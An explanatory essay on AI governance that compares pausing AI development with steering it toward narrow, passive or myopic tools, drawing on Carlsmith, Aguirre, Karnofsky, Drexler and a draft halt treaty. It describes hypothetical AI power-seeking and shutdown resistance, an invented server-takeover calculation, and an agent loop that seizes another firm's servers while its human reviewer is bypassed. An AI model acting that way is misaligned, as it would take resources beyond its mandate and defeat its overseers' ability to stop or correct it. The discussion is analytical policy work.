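# Steering versus Pausing: Using Governance to Shape Which AI Capabilities Are Built

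## What it means to steer AI and not only to pause it

Steering artificial intelligence (AI) means using laws, funding and company policy to favour some kinds of AI system over others, changing the direction of development as well as its speed. If some AI is too dangerous to build now, one possible response is to steer developers towards building something else rather than stop development.

A pause halts or delays the development of more capable AI in general. A steering policy lets much of this work continue but blocks particular kinds of system or funds other kinds. A ban on AI that runs a company without supervision would be steering, and so would a large public fund for AI that designs vaccines. Speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones is called differential technology development. Pausing and steering by prohibition are both forms of capability restraint, which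 means deliberately delaying or not building AI systems that developers could build.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, uses that last term throughout a series of essays on AI safety. An early essay places each developer on a scale of AI capability. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built so far, and its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build safely. Safety research extends the range, and restraint keeps the frontier inside it.

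AI capability has many dimensions rather than a single scale, as Carlsmith grants in a footnote, and what matters is staying out of the unsafe regions. Restraint can therefore mean changing direction as well as slowing down or stopping. The essay compares AI development to an expedition through a dark cave with patches of toxic slime, where the explorers can wait while a heat lamp melts the slime or walk around it. Carlsmith's possible goals include both a global pause and a moratorium on autonomous general agents that still allows more tool-like systems. In a 2026 essay on restraint in the same series, Carlsmith describes it as partly a matter of "actively steering".

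If only the dangerous kind of system can deliver the large benefits of AI, then steering is just a pause with some exemptions. But if safer kinds of system can deliver most of those benefits, a general pause gives them up needlessly.

### The three properties that steering would limit

Proposals for steering mostly aim at three properties of a system: its generality, its agency and the length of its planning horizon.

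Generality is the breadth of tasks at which a system is capable. A narrow system is capable at one task or a small family of tasks, and a general system at most kinds of cognitive work. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wants to bar systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, connects breadth with predictability. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he notes that a top chess program makes moves no human could foresee, but it only plays chess. A general system's range of behaviour, by contrast, is itself hard to foresee. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, and the model picked up abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended.

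Agency is the ability to choose and carry out many steps toward a goal with little human direction. It comes in degrees, and researchers have not agreed on a definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) set out seven influential definitions in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which would seem to include a thermostat. A 2023 definition requires actions that keep contributing to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour beforehand. The review *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) lists attributes drawn from 21 scholarly works, including autonomy, goal complexity and "temporal coherence", a recent term related to a system's memory.

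A system's planning horizon is how far into the future its goals extend. Developers would train a myopic system to pursue only immediate or near-term results. The horizon is different from the length of the tasks a system can finish, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest gauging by how long people need for the same work. A system might spend a whole day on a programming job without aiming for anything beyond its completion.

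Existing systems show that these properties vary separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four such systems on scales from 0 to 5. Their scales do not match the three properties exactly. Agency corresponds to two scales, one for autonomy and one for how much the system can affect its surroundings, and the closest scale to planning horizon is goal complexity.

| System | Generality | Autonomy | Effect on surroundings | Goal complexity |
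|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Waymo (driverless car) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The Waymo car is narrow and highly autonomous. It can only drive, but it picks its route, handles obstacles and obeys traffic rules without a human driver, and its mistakes affect people on public roads. ChatGPT-3.5 is nearly the opposite. It can translate, advise and write code, but it only responds to requests and leaves any action to the user. AlphaGo works through a long sequence of moves toward a single goal, but only on a Go board. Another example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Aguirre lists it as narrow, and it is also passive, since it returns a structure and a scientist decides what to do with it.

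The two chat models are the most useful pair to compare for policy. They get the same score for generality, but Claude scores one point higher in each of the other columns. Much of the difference comes from what its developer added around the model, including tools such as a web browser. Many such products also have a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its outputs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that one underlying model can have very different profiles, depending on its environment and tools. Some of a product's agency therefore comes from outside the trained model, and a regulator who looked only at the model would miss it.

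These scores are two researchers' judgements about four systems, not measurements, but the pattern is fairly clear. For any two of generality, autonomy and goal complexity, the table includes a pair of systems that rank one way on the first property and the opposite way on the second. AlphaGo, for instance, scores above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy but below it on goal complexity. No pair of systems shows such a reversal between effect on surroundings and goal complexity, which may be an accident of the sample or a sign that complicated goals tend to come with real power to act.

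### Why goal-directed systems worry researchers

An AI system that had to maximise a firm's profits over ten years, and chose actions by predicting their consequences, would benefit from more money, more computing power and wider access to other computers. These would help just as much if its job were to cure a disease or prove theorems. Shutting the system down or replacing its goal would ruin any of these projects. A good enough planner will therefore find reasons to gather resources and prevent people from shutting it down, even if nobody instructed it to do either. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The resulting behaviour is usually called power-seeking.

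An invented example shows why the horizon matters. Suppose that taking over an extra server uses up ten steps in which a system would otherwise be working, but makes every later step 25% more productive. If the system counts results over H steps, it completes H units of work without the server and 1.25 × (H − 10) units with it, so the takeover increases its output only when H is greater than 50. A system that plans twenty steps ahead therefore leaves the server alone, while one that plans a thousand steps ahead gets about 24% more done by taking it.

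Limiting each of the other two properties makes a different step of the argument fail. A chess program has no representation of its operators or its power supply, so it cannot make plans about them. A system that only prints its plan needs a person to carry it out, and that person may notice a problem with the plan.

The argument concerns what a capable planner with a long-term goal would have reason to do. Whether ordinary training produces such planners is a separate question, and other motives might outweigh that reason in those it does produce. In a footnote to the earlier essay, Carlsmith maintains that the same reasoning applies with similar force to beings with human motives. On this view, people live comfortably with one another largely because society limits what any one person can do, not because humans have a record of turning down power when offered it. If that is right, limits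 on what a system can do would be worth having even if its developer felt sure of its motives.

### The origin of "tool AI"

The best-known early proposal to build AI with intelligence but without agency came in 2012 from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. People kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute expected somebody to build an AI far more intelligent than humans, and it worked on the theory of how to make such an AI "Friendly", meaning that its goals would be in harmony with human ones.

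In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky declined to recommend the institute. He wrote that even if it built its AI with an apparently airtight argument that the AI was Friendly, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the argument, he would still put the probability of a disastrous outcome above 90%. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, but admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure.

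Karnofsky took his alternative from Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking the user would serve. He then wrote the difference between tools and agents as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating, from a fixed data set D, the action A that would maximise some parameter P. An agent then executes A, while a tool describes A to the user, along with its likely consequences and the other actions that scored well.

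Karnofsky wrote that programmers can separate calculation from execution in most or all modern software, and he guessed, without great confidence, that the same is true of intelligence in general. If so, one could build a "tool-AGI", an artificial general intelligence that makes recommendations but never acts. Later writers use "tool AI" more broadly to mean AI that people direct and control and that does not combine high autonomy, generality and capability, so the term also covers powerful narrow systems.

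Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and conceded that Karnofsky's complaints, including the one about tool AI, were either correct or not yet clearly answered in the institute's writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher there, had however argued earlier that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, because it must decide how to think and what to learn. Karnofsky found this vague and thought that ordinary software was evidence against it. He had a similar complaint about a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro, which people often cited to him as showing that advanced AI would have certain goals. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a post that reprints this part of the critique, includes his objection that Omohundro had defined AI from the start as something that has goals and acts on them.

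Readers of that post raised a more practical difficulty. One pointed out that a tool AI can fairly easily become an agent AI, and that people would still want agents as much as before. This follows from Karnofsky's own scheme, because if one programmer can replace "execute A" with "describe A", another can change it back. Karnofsky had seen part of the problem. He considered that people might build agents to gain power and outrun rival teams, and he thought the right response would be security measures to stop them from launching unsafe agents, which is already a proposal about governance more than about software design. The sceptical essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the tool AI idea back a year earlier, to a 2011 discussion between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

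### The leading systems in late 2026

Companies have since made the change those readers expected to general models. OpenAI released its "always-on" Dots agents in September 2026 and runs them on GPT-6 Astra, a model it had launched the same month (International Business Times, *OpenAI Is Entering The Agent Field With 'Dots'*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI takes on Meta with dots agent in autonomous AI push* attributed the launch to competition among AI companies to get beyond chatbots and sell software that acts for its users. Anthropic followed in October with a personal agent called Claude Duet, at first only as a research preview, with a waiting list for paying subscribers (CBS News, *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*, 2026). *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) described the companies as racing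 for a place in people's daily routines. By then, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was claiming more than 10 million users for the company's own agent, Muse.

General models can also do more than they used to. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, lists recent examples. AI translated a software project of about 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. It also found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. The report describes human-level general AI as a concrete target for the coming decade at many of the largest AI organisations.

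In 2012 Karnofsky could fairly say that practically all software ran, or could run, as a tool. In late 2026 the leading products are general models working as agents, so they combine two of the three properties, generality and agency. How far ahead their goals reach is much less clear. Narrow systems like AlphaFold and driverless cars already do valuable work, so a steering policy has real examples of what to encourage. But a pause on new development could leave today's agents on sale, while a steering policy would have to either withdraw some of them or set its limit just above them and enforce it against companies that plan to exceed it.

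## The case for building tools and barring autonomous general systems

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes rules that become stricter as an AI system combines more of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. By intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks, and he treats long-range planning as part of autonomy. He uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean only a system that matches or exceeds top human performance on all three at once. Under his rules, developers could build AGI only with safety guarantees that he thinks nobody can yet give.

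### Why the combination is dangerous

Aguirre worries least about systems with only one strong property. A bot that bids in auctions acts on its own but can only bid. A small language model can discuss anything but is neither expert nor independent, and AlphaGo excels only at Go. Systems with two strong properties are more useful and riskier, and he would allow them under careful management. A system with all three can do a whole job without a person, so an employer can replace workers instead of equipping them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded and now runs, works on large-scale risks from technology. It cites OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as evidence that replacement is the aim.

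Aguirre's other worry is control. The head of a company cannot follow everything the staff do, but with the right people can still understand the big picture and make decisions. Aguirre imagines everyone else in the company working a hundred times faster. Between one morning's decisions and the next, the staff would do nearly five months of work. He also appeals to Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds roughly that a controller needs as many knobs as the system has degrees of freedom. He admits that such results are not a proof. The law also concerns control over everything a system does, whereas somebody who only wants to stop the system needs just one working knob. The argument therefore applies most strongly to a system that has reasons to disable that knob.

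Much of his case would hold even if AGI were perfectly obedient. Its owner could do without most other people's labour, and a rival power that feared a decisive military advantage would act before the owner gained one.

### Limits on computing power

The policy would first require developers to report the computation behind any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. In early 2025 about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach that speed, and at that rate 10²⁵ operations take just under four months. When a small model is trained on a larger model's outputs, the accounting rules in *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes* count the larger model's computation too. Otherwise a developer could train one giant model and sell compact versions while reporting almost none of the computation behind them.

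Aguirre then proposes hard caps a hundred times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for operation. No system had been trained with that much compute when the essay appeared in March 2025. The caps apply to every model, however narrow or passive, so this part of the package amounts to a pause on scale. Aguirre's sample timetable opens with a step called "Pause", in which the US government asks companies to stop any training run that might pass the limit. The government could lift the pause if other countries refused to follow.

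Within about a year, companies would have to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and large clusters of chips would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The US, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The new agency could lower the caps as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could offer provable guarantees of safety.

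Aguirre thinks governments could enforce all this because so few companies make the hardware. One firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. Inspectors could also check where a chip is if it held a secret key for signing its replies to their messages. If a signed reply arrives within a thousandth of a second of the inspector's message, the chip must be less than 150 kilometres away, since no signal can make the return trip faster than light.

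Aguirre admits that the caps may not stay useful for long. He cites a study finding that the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take about 6 × 10²⁵ in three years, far below the limit. He also calls a compute cap a blunt tool that is unlikely to prevent a disruptive AGI unless it is quite low. Its main purpose is to block superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and other rules have to shape which systems are built below the cap.

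### Liability and licences

Liability rules could come first, because courts already hold companies responsible for damage they cause. A victim must usually show that somebody was at fault, which is hard when nobody understands how a system works. For systems strong in all three properties, Aguirre would hold developers and operators liable for harm whether or not they were careless, and leave them to divide the damages among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and judges could order a dangerous project to stop.

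A developer is exempt from this regime if it shows that its system is weak (roughly, below expert level at its intended tasks), narrow (built for a fixed and limited set of tasks) or passive (unable to do much without direct human control, even after modest modification). The developer is also exempt if it gives strong evidence that the system is safe, or keeps compute under a threshold set at no more than a tenth of the caps. A company that could sell the same capable general model as an adviser or as an independent worker would therefore take on far more legal risk by selling it as the independent worker.

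Licensing would follow, with requirements that rise through five risk tiers.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; may include a safety case that national authorities approve |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
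| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus a permanent off-switch and other safeguards |
| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre's examples include GPT-4, which is strong only in generality, and AlphaFold, which is strong only in intelligence, so both belong in RT-1. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned several games without knowing their rules, is strong in both and belongs at least in RT-2. The general agents on sale in late 2026 would probably fall into RT-3. The number of strengths doesn't fully determine the tier, since Aguirre would move an expert virology system up a tier even if it were narrow and passive, because its answers could be dangerous by themselves.

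The definition of autonomy poses a harder problem because it also covers any system that people could easily make autonomous. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that greatly increasing one property tends to increase the others, and that a highly capable general system may be hard to keep from becoming an agent. If he is right, RT-2 would lose its most valuable systems, the passive advisers with expert knowledge of every field, because they would belong in RT-3. He suggests myopic training, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without goals of its own, is a similar approach. Courts would also need a definition of autonomy that lawyers could apply.

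### What society would give up

Aguirre's answer is that "we may lose surprisingly little". He gives three reasons, and they are not equally strong.

One argument is that people have barely begun to use the AI they already have. He quotes Michael Webb, an economist and former DeepMind researcher, who thought that systems of GPT-4's size, with further refinement but no larger successors, could power "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth". This is one economist's guess, and even if he is right that stopping would leave plenty to do, going further might still add a lot. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a freeze at its size would probably have ruled out some of the later programming feats that Google DeepMind's researchers list.

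Narrow systems make a better case for building tools because they are already superhuman at particular tasks, often with very little computation. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. Aguirre offers driverless cars as a counterexample, since a car needs broad knowledge of the world to handle rare situations safely. For such tasks he suggests a compromise in which developers use perhaps half of their computation for general training and the other half for a narrow range of skills. The resulting system would be superhuman in its speciality and close to human elsewhere, but regulators might have to treat it as a general system because it would be less narrow.

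His last reason is that human experts can do the science if they have good tools. He points out that nuclear physics already has its physicists, and that biologists and chemists want powerful AI to work with. How much the tools speed up research depends on how much work the experts must still do themselves. If they must do a fifth of a project at their old speed, even instantaneous tools make the project only five times faster. A growth model from the research organisation RAND attempts to estimate the wider economic loss.

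In the chapter *Engineering the future* of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre concedes that waiting to build AGI will delay cures for all diseases, and he calls this "a real cost." But he argues that waiting is reversible, because people can still build AGI once they know how to do so safely, and almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits. If they rush and fail, they may not get a second attempt.

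Whether waiting for AGI is worthwhile depends heavily on whose losses count, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that AGI would bring the same benefit every year for N years, that waiting forfeits the first d years, and that rushing adds a probability p of losing everything. Waiting is better whenever p is greater than d/N. For a civilisation with 1,000 years ahead, a 20-year delay is worthwhile if it removes an added risk of more than 2%. For a person with 40 years left, the added risk must exceed 50%. For someone who dies during the delay of a disease that AGI would have cured, the loss is permanent. The calculation assumes that delay lowers the risk, which requires researchers to use the time well and governments to keep enforcing the restrictions as training gets cheaper.

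### Many services in place of one agent

People could recover some of the generality that Aguirre gives up in single systems by combining them. He cites comprehensive AI services, a model that the engineer K. Eric Drexler set out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler describes AI by the tasks it performs rather than as a mind. Translation, image recognition and the design of an aircraft part are each a service. On this account, general intelligence is the ability to supply whatever service people want, including developing new services.

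A client might ask for a system that schedules hospital operations. Some services would interpret the request, ask for clarification and propose a design, and others would build the system, test it and monitor it in use. The finished scheduler would be a stable product that does one job. It would not need the ability to develop new AI, and its developers could test it thoroughly before release.

Drexler's favourite example is a translation system with more knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry than any person. This knowledge improves its translations, but each job ends when the text is translated. If developers optimise the system for quality and efficiency, they give it no incentive to spend computation on anything else. A system can therefore have broad knowledge and a very short planning horizon, in which case the usual argument that AI systems will seek power does not apply.

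The model also covers AI that improves AI. Drexler reasons that AI will speed up AI research because that research consists of human tasks, which AI will gradually automate. This improvement takes place across a collection of research tools, and no single program has to rewrite itself. He concludes that a self-transforming agent would offer nothing the services could not, so people would have little incentive to build one.

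Drexler expects services to reach superintelligent levels, and he thinks basic AI research could run fast and safely with relatively little human guidance. Aguirre borrows Drexler's architecture but wants caps that would stop that kind of acceleration.

Drexler's model has had mixed results as a forecast. He always allowed for agents with limited tasks, and an assistant that books a flight is more limited than a system that redesigns itself. But by late 2026 a single general model was doing work that he had pictured many specialised services doing. Aguirre concedes that modular systems may take more engineering than one large network. He sees this as another reason for compute caps, which would make modular systems the more practical choice.

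### Whether a set of tools can become an agent

One objection is that people could assemble harmless tools into something that behaves as an agent. Suppose a firm connects four services in a loop. One predicts markets, another proposes business plans, a third scores each plan by its expected profit over ten years, and a fourth carries out the highest-scoring plan. Each service finishes its job in seconds and has no goal beyond it, but the loop as a whole still picks the actions that a ten-year profit-maximiser would pick. If taking over another company's servers scores well, the fourth service will do it. An inspector who examined each model's training might miss the long horizon, because it comes from the scoring rule.

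Drexler argues that a group of AI systems need not pursue any single goal and that developers can easily disrupt collusion among its members. Both claims may be right, but they show only that a group of systems need not be an agent, and the firm in the example has deliberately built a group that is one. Drexler accepts that organisations and societies can be drawn toward acquiring resources and protecting themselves, and he lists the conditions for avoiding "emergent agent-like behaviors" as a topic for further study.

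Aguirre answers that people should build composite systems they can monitor. No component would come close to AGI, and ordinary software would connect some of them. The components would exchange messages humans can understand, even where a private code would be more efficient, and humans would make the important decisions. Where a system did act on its own, its developer would have to state the probability of a failure and justify that estimate. He hopes that mathematical proofs will eventually provide such guarantees, though at present they work only for fairly short programs and simple properties. In the firm's case, a manager would read the winning plan before it was carried out.

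His legal rules fit this answer fairly well. The speed cap applies to connected networks as a whole, and the accounting adds up the computation of every model that contributed to an output. A regulator could therefore put the firm's cycle in RT-3 if the cycle as a whole was expert, general and unsupervised, even if its parts were modest.

The weak point is the manager, whose review slows the firm down. If the services take ten seconds per cycle and the manager takes ten minutes to review a plan, removing the manager makes the firm about sixty times faster. As in Aguirre's example of the hundredfold-faster company, a reviewer who cannot keep up will end up approving plans unread. Drexler counters that human guidance helps make an application useful, because clients have to say what they want. This is convincing for the design of a building but much less so for thousands of routine purchases.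 Monitored composites are therefore a real alternative to agents where people accept the reviewer's pace. Elsewhere, firms will keep the reviewer only if the threat of liability outweighs the profit from speed.

### From an essay to a political programme

Max Tegmark, a physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, was campaigning for tool AI before Aguirre's essay appeared. At a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2024, he called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). In his essay *The Hopium Wars*, he argues that democracies should not race China to powerful AI because only the machines would win. When critics doubted that tools are safe, he replied that he counts an AI as a tool only if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that people can control it. Tool AI is then safe by definition, but it is unclear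 how many useful systems would qualify.

In October 2025 the institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. More than 700 people had signed by launch day (AFP, *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest*, 2025), and the total later passed 71,000. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

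Not all signatories describe the statement the same way. One, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the institute's own reading that leading figures want controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education rather than a slowdown. In a US poll published by the institute, 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, a condition that may have made the position easy to accept.

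The wording would bar a different set of systems than Aguirre would. It does not mention autonomy, so it would forbid a superhuman general adviser that never acts. It would also allow an autonomous general system at ordinary human level, which could still put many people out of work. The demand itself does not include support for tools, which appear only in an introductory note, so someone who wanted to stop all frontier development could sign it as readily as Aguirre did.

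Two documents from 2026 give the tools more prominence. In January a coalition that included conservatives, progressives, labour unions and faith groups met in New Orleans and drew up the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It sets no compute limits. It repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence and adds demands for off-switches on powerful systems and a ban on designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. Highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable would need independent review before development. This is stricter than Aguirre's tiers, which require approval before training only when all three properties are present.

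The institute followed in May with a roadmap called *A Better Path for AI*. In the announcement, which the signatory Donline (2026) reposted in *The biggest AI companies are racing to replace humans*, the institute promises safety requirements that grow with capability and risk, and controls on computing power that block superintelligence but leave other development open. It also promises an "autonomy-responsibility framework" to give controllable tools a commercial advantage over autonomous agents. Aguirre argued for purpose-built tools under human control on the institute's podcast that month, in *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2026). The programme keeps the caps, liability and tiers of the 2025 essay, but its commercial incentives now specifically discourage autonomy, which AI companies have been competing to add.

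## The cases for a full halt and for restraint in stages

Aguirre would let developers keep building below his caps, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to stop the development of more capable AI first. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom summarises their demand as a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

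Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence to be built eventually. They would use a halt to make some people far more intelligent than today's geniuses, and those people would then work on alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that are safe for humans.

### Why stop before steering

Four of the institute's researchers turned this position into a policy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a full treaty and explains why weaker measures would not be enough. Training a modern AI adjusts up to trillions of numbers, and nobody can set those numbers by hand to give the system a chosen goal. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities a training run will produce either. A regulator who wanted to permit safe designs and forbid dangerous ones would therefore have to judge a system before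 anyone knew what it could do.

Restrictions are also easier to enforce before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Until then, inspectors only have to prevent large training runs. Afterward, they must also control how people use the system, which is much more intrusive. Meanwhile, chips spread to more places, and governments have more reason to build secret facilities.

Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, so a government could accept their policy without sharing the book's near-certainty. But it would have to persuade other governments to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

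### What the draft treaty would ban and permit

The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China and prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was trained with about three times as much compute as the treaty would allow, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Developers could still do runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP if they showed the coalition all their code and data, used only approved techniques and got written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of older models would be limited to 10²³ FLOP, because nobody can recall published models, but governments can stop people from substantially improving them.

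Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with a small cluster would be impractical.

People could keep using existing AI, including the versions of ChatGPT available when the treaty took effect. Research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials, climate models and robots for specific tasks would remain legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities. The coalition's technical body could also make exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests, and let such projects exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision.

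The halt therefore includes some steering, but it differs from Aguirre's plan mainly in its default. The treaty would ban a large new system unless its purpose earned an exemption, whereas Aguirre would allow one below his caps if the developer met the requirements for its risk tier. Either the United States or China could veto an exemption, so a medical system that also looked useful to an army might never get one.

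### Why a ban may be easier to verify

Inspectors can enforce a compute limit by checking how many chips a facility has, how fast the chips run and for how long. They can also make large training runs physically difficult, without reading any code, by allowing only slow network cables between the chips. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together must exchange data much faster than chips that run a finished one, so the owner could still serve customers but could not train a large new model.

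Approving a design takes far more information than enforcing a complete stop. The treaty's rules for medium-sized training runs, for example, require all the code and data. Carlsmith's 2026 essay on capability restraint examines the problem this creates between rivals. If an American company had to prove to an international body that its next system was safe, it would have to reveal its methods to staff who might be working for China, and any secret Chinese project could then use those methods. A complete stop does not require anyone to share such secrets.

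Arms control has a precedent for setting limits according to what inspectors can verify. Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 test ban treaty still allowed underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

But the halt is more complicated than a compute limit, because it also bans research into better algorithms, which people can do without a conspicuous building. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to watch the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. Carlsmith thinks high confidence in compliance would take frightening levels of surveillance, and he points to the Soviet Union's large biological weapons programme, which ran for years despite a treaty.

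The draft also assumes that people can safely keep using the models they have. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its model Claude accounted for more than 80% of code contributions to the company's codebase, according to Quartz (2026). A coalition that left such models running would have to check whether anybody was using them for forbidden research, the harder job that an early halt was supposed to avoid. The case for an easily verified ban was therefore stronger in 2025 than it is now.

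### Carlsmith's case for stages

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, agrees that humanity may need to hold back AI development to survive, but he doubts that a plan should consist only of stopping. He thinks it should also let safety research continue, allow benign applications, and include greenlighting, which means permitting the next step in development once a developer meets a stated safety standard. Developers would have to meet the standard again at every stage. He compares this to the "responsible scaling policies" of some AI companies, which tie precautions to a system's level of capability.

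He thinks this could work within one country much as it does in other industries. A company would submit a safety case to a neutral regulator, just as an aircraft maker must satisfy an aviation authority that builds no planes itself. Doing this internationally is harder because of the secrets involved.

Carlsmith argues for steering on the grounds that narrow, less agentic or more myopic AI may have a large range of benign applications, which could in principle provide many of the same benefits as dangerous systems. He also expects governments to be more willing to adopt a plan that allows benign uses and has a path to greenlighting. He admits in a footnote that this is not obvious, since "just shut it all down" is simpler and may be closer to what many supporters want. The *Statement on Superintelligence* lends this caveat some support, since it drew tens of thousands of signatures without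 demanding anything for tools.

He is less optimistic than Aguirre about the trade-offs, which he guesses will "bite harder" than advocates of such strategies tend to hope, though he does not estimate by how much.

Carlsmith does not think tool AI can be a permanent settlement either. A tools-only world, like a global pause, avoids the problem of making superintelligent agents safe without solving it. Governments would have to keep strict controls in place for ever, which would be difficult and perhaps dangerous, and permanently giving up the potential benefits of superintelligence might be catastrophic. He therefore treats both policies as "way-stations". His earlier essay describes a good way-station as one that makes the rest of the journey clearly easier. For example, a narrow AI scientist might help researchers build accurate computer copies of human brains, which could then work on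 alignment much faster than people can.

Aguirre, too, would eventually allow AGI if developers could guarantee its safety, so he and Carlsmith disagree mainly about how high the standard should be. Carlsmith warns against demanding something like a formal proof, because waiting also has risks.

### What a year of delay costs

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. Carlsmith also assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war. To be generous to opponents of delay, he supposes that safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks. He concludes that waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

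Such figures come from a short calculation. Let P be the chance of catastrophe if developers launch superintelligence now, c the amount a year of safety work would reduce P, and h the chance of dying from something else during that year. A person's chance of living to see a safe superintelligence is 1 − P if developers launch now and (1 − h)(1 − P + c) if they wait a year. Waiting raises this chance when c is greater than h(1 − P)/(1 − h).

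If P is 20%, an ordinary person with an h of 0.75% should want to wait a year if doing so cuts AI risk by more than 0.60 percentage points. Somebody who cares only about whether civilisation survives would use an h of 0.1%, so a cut of more than 0.08 points would be enough. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve this for at least the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

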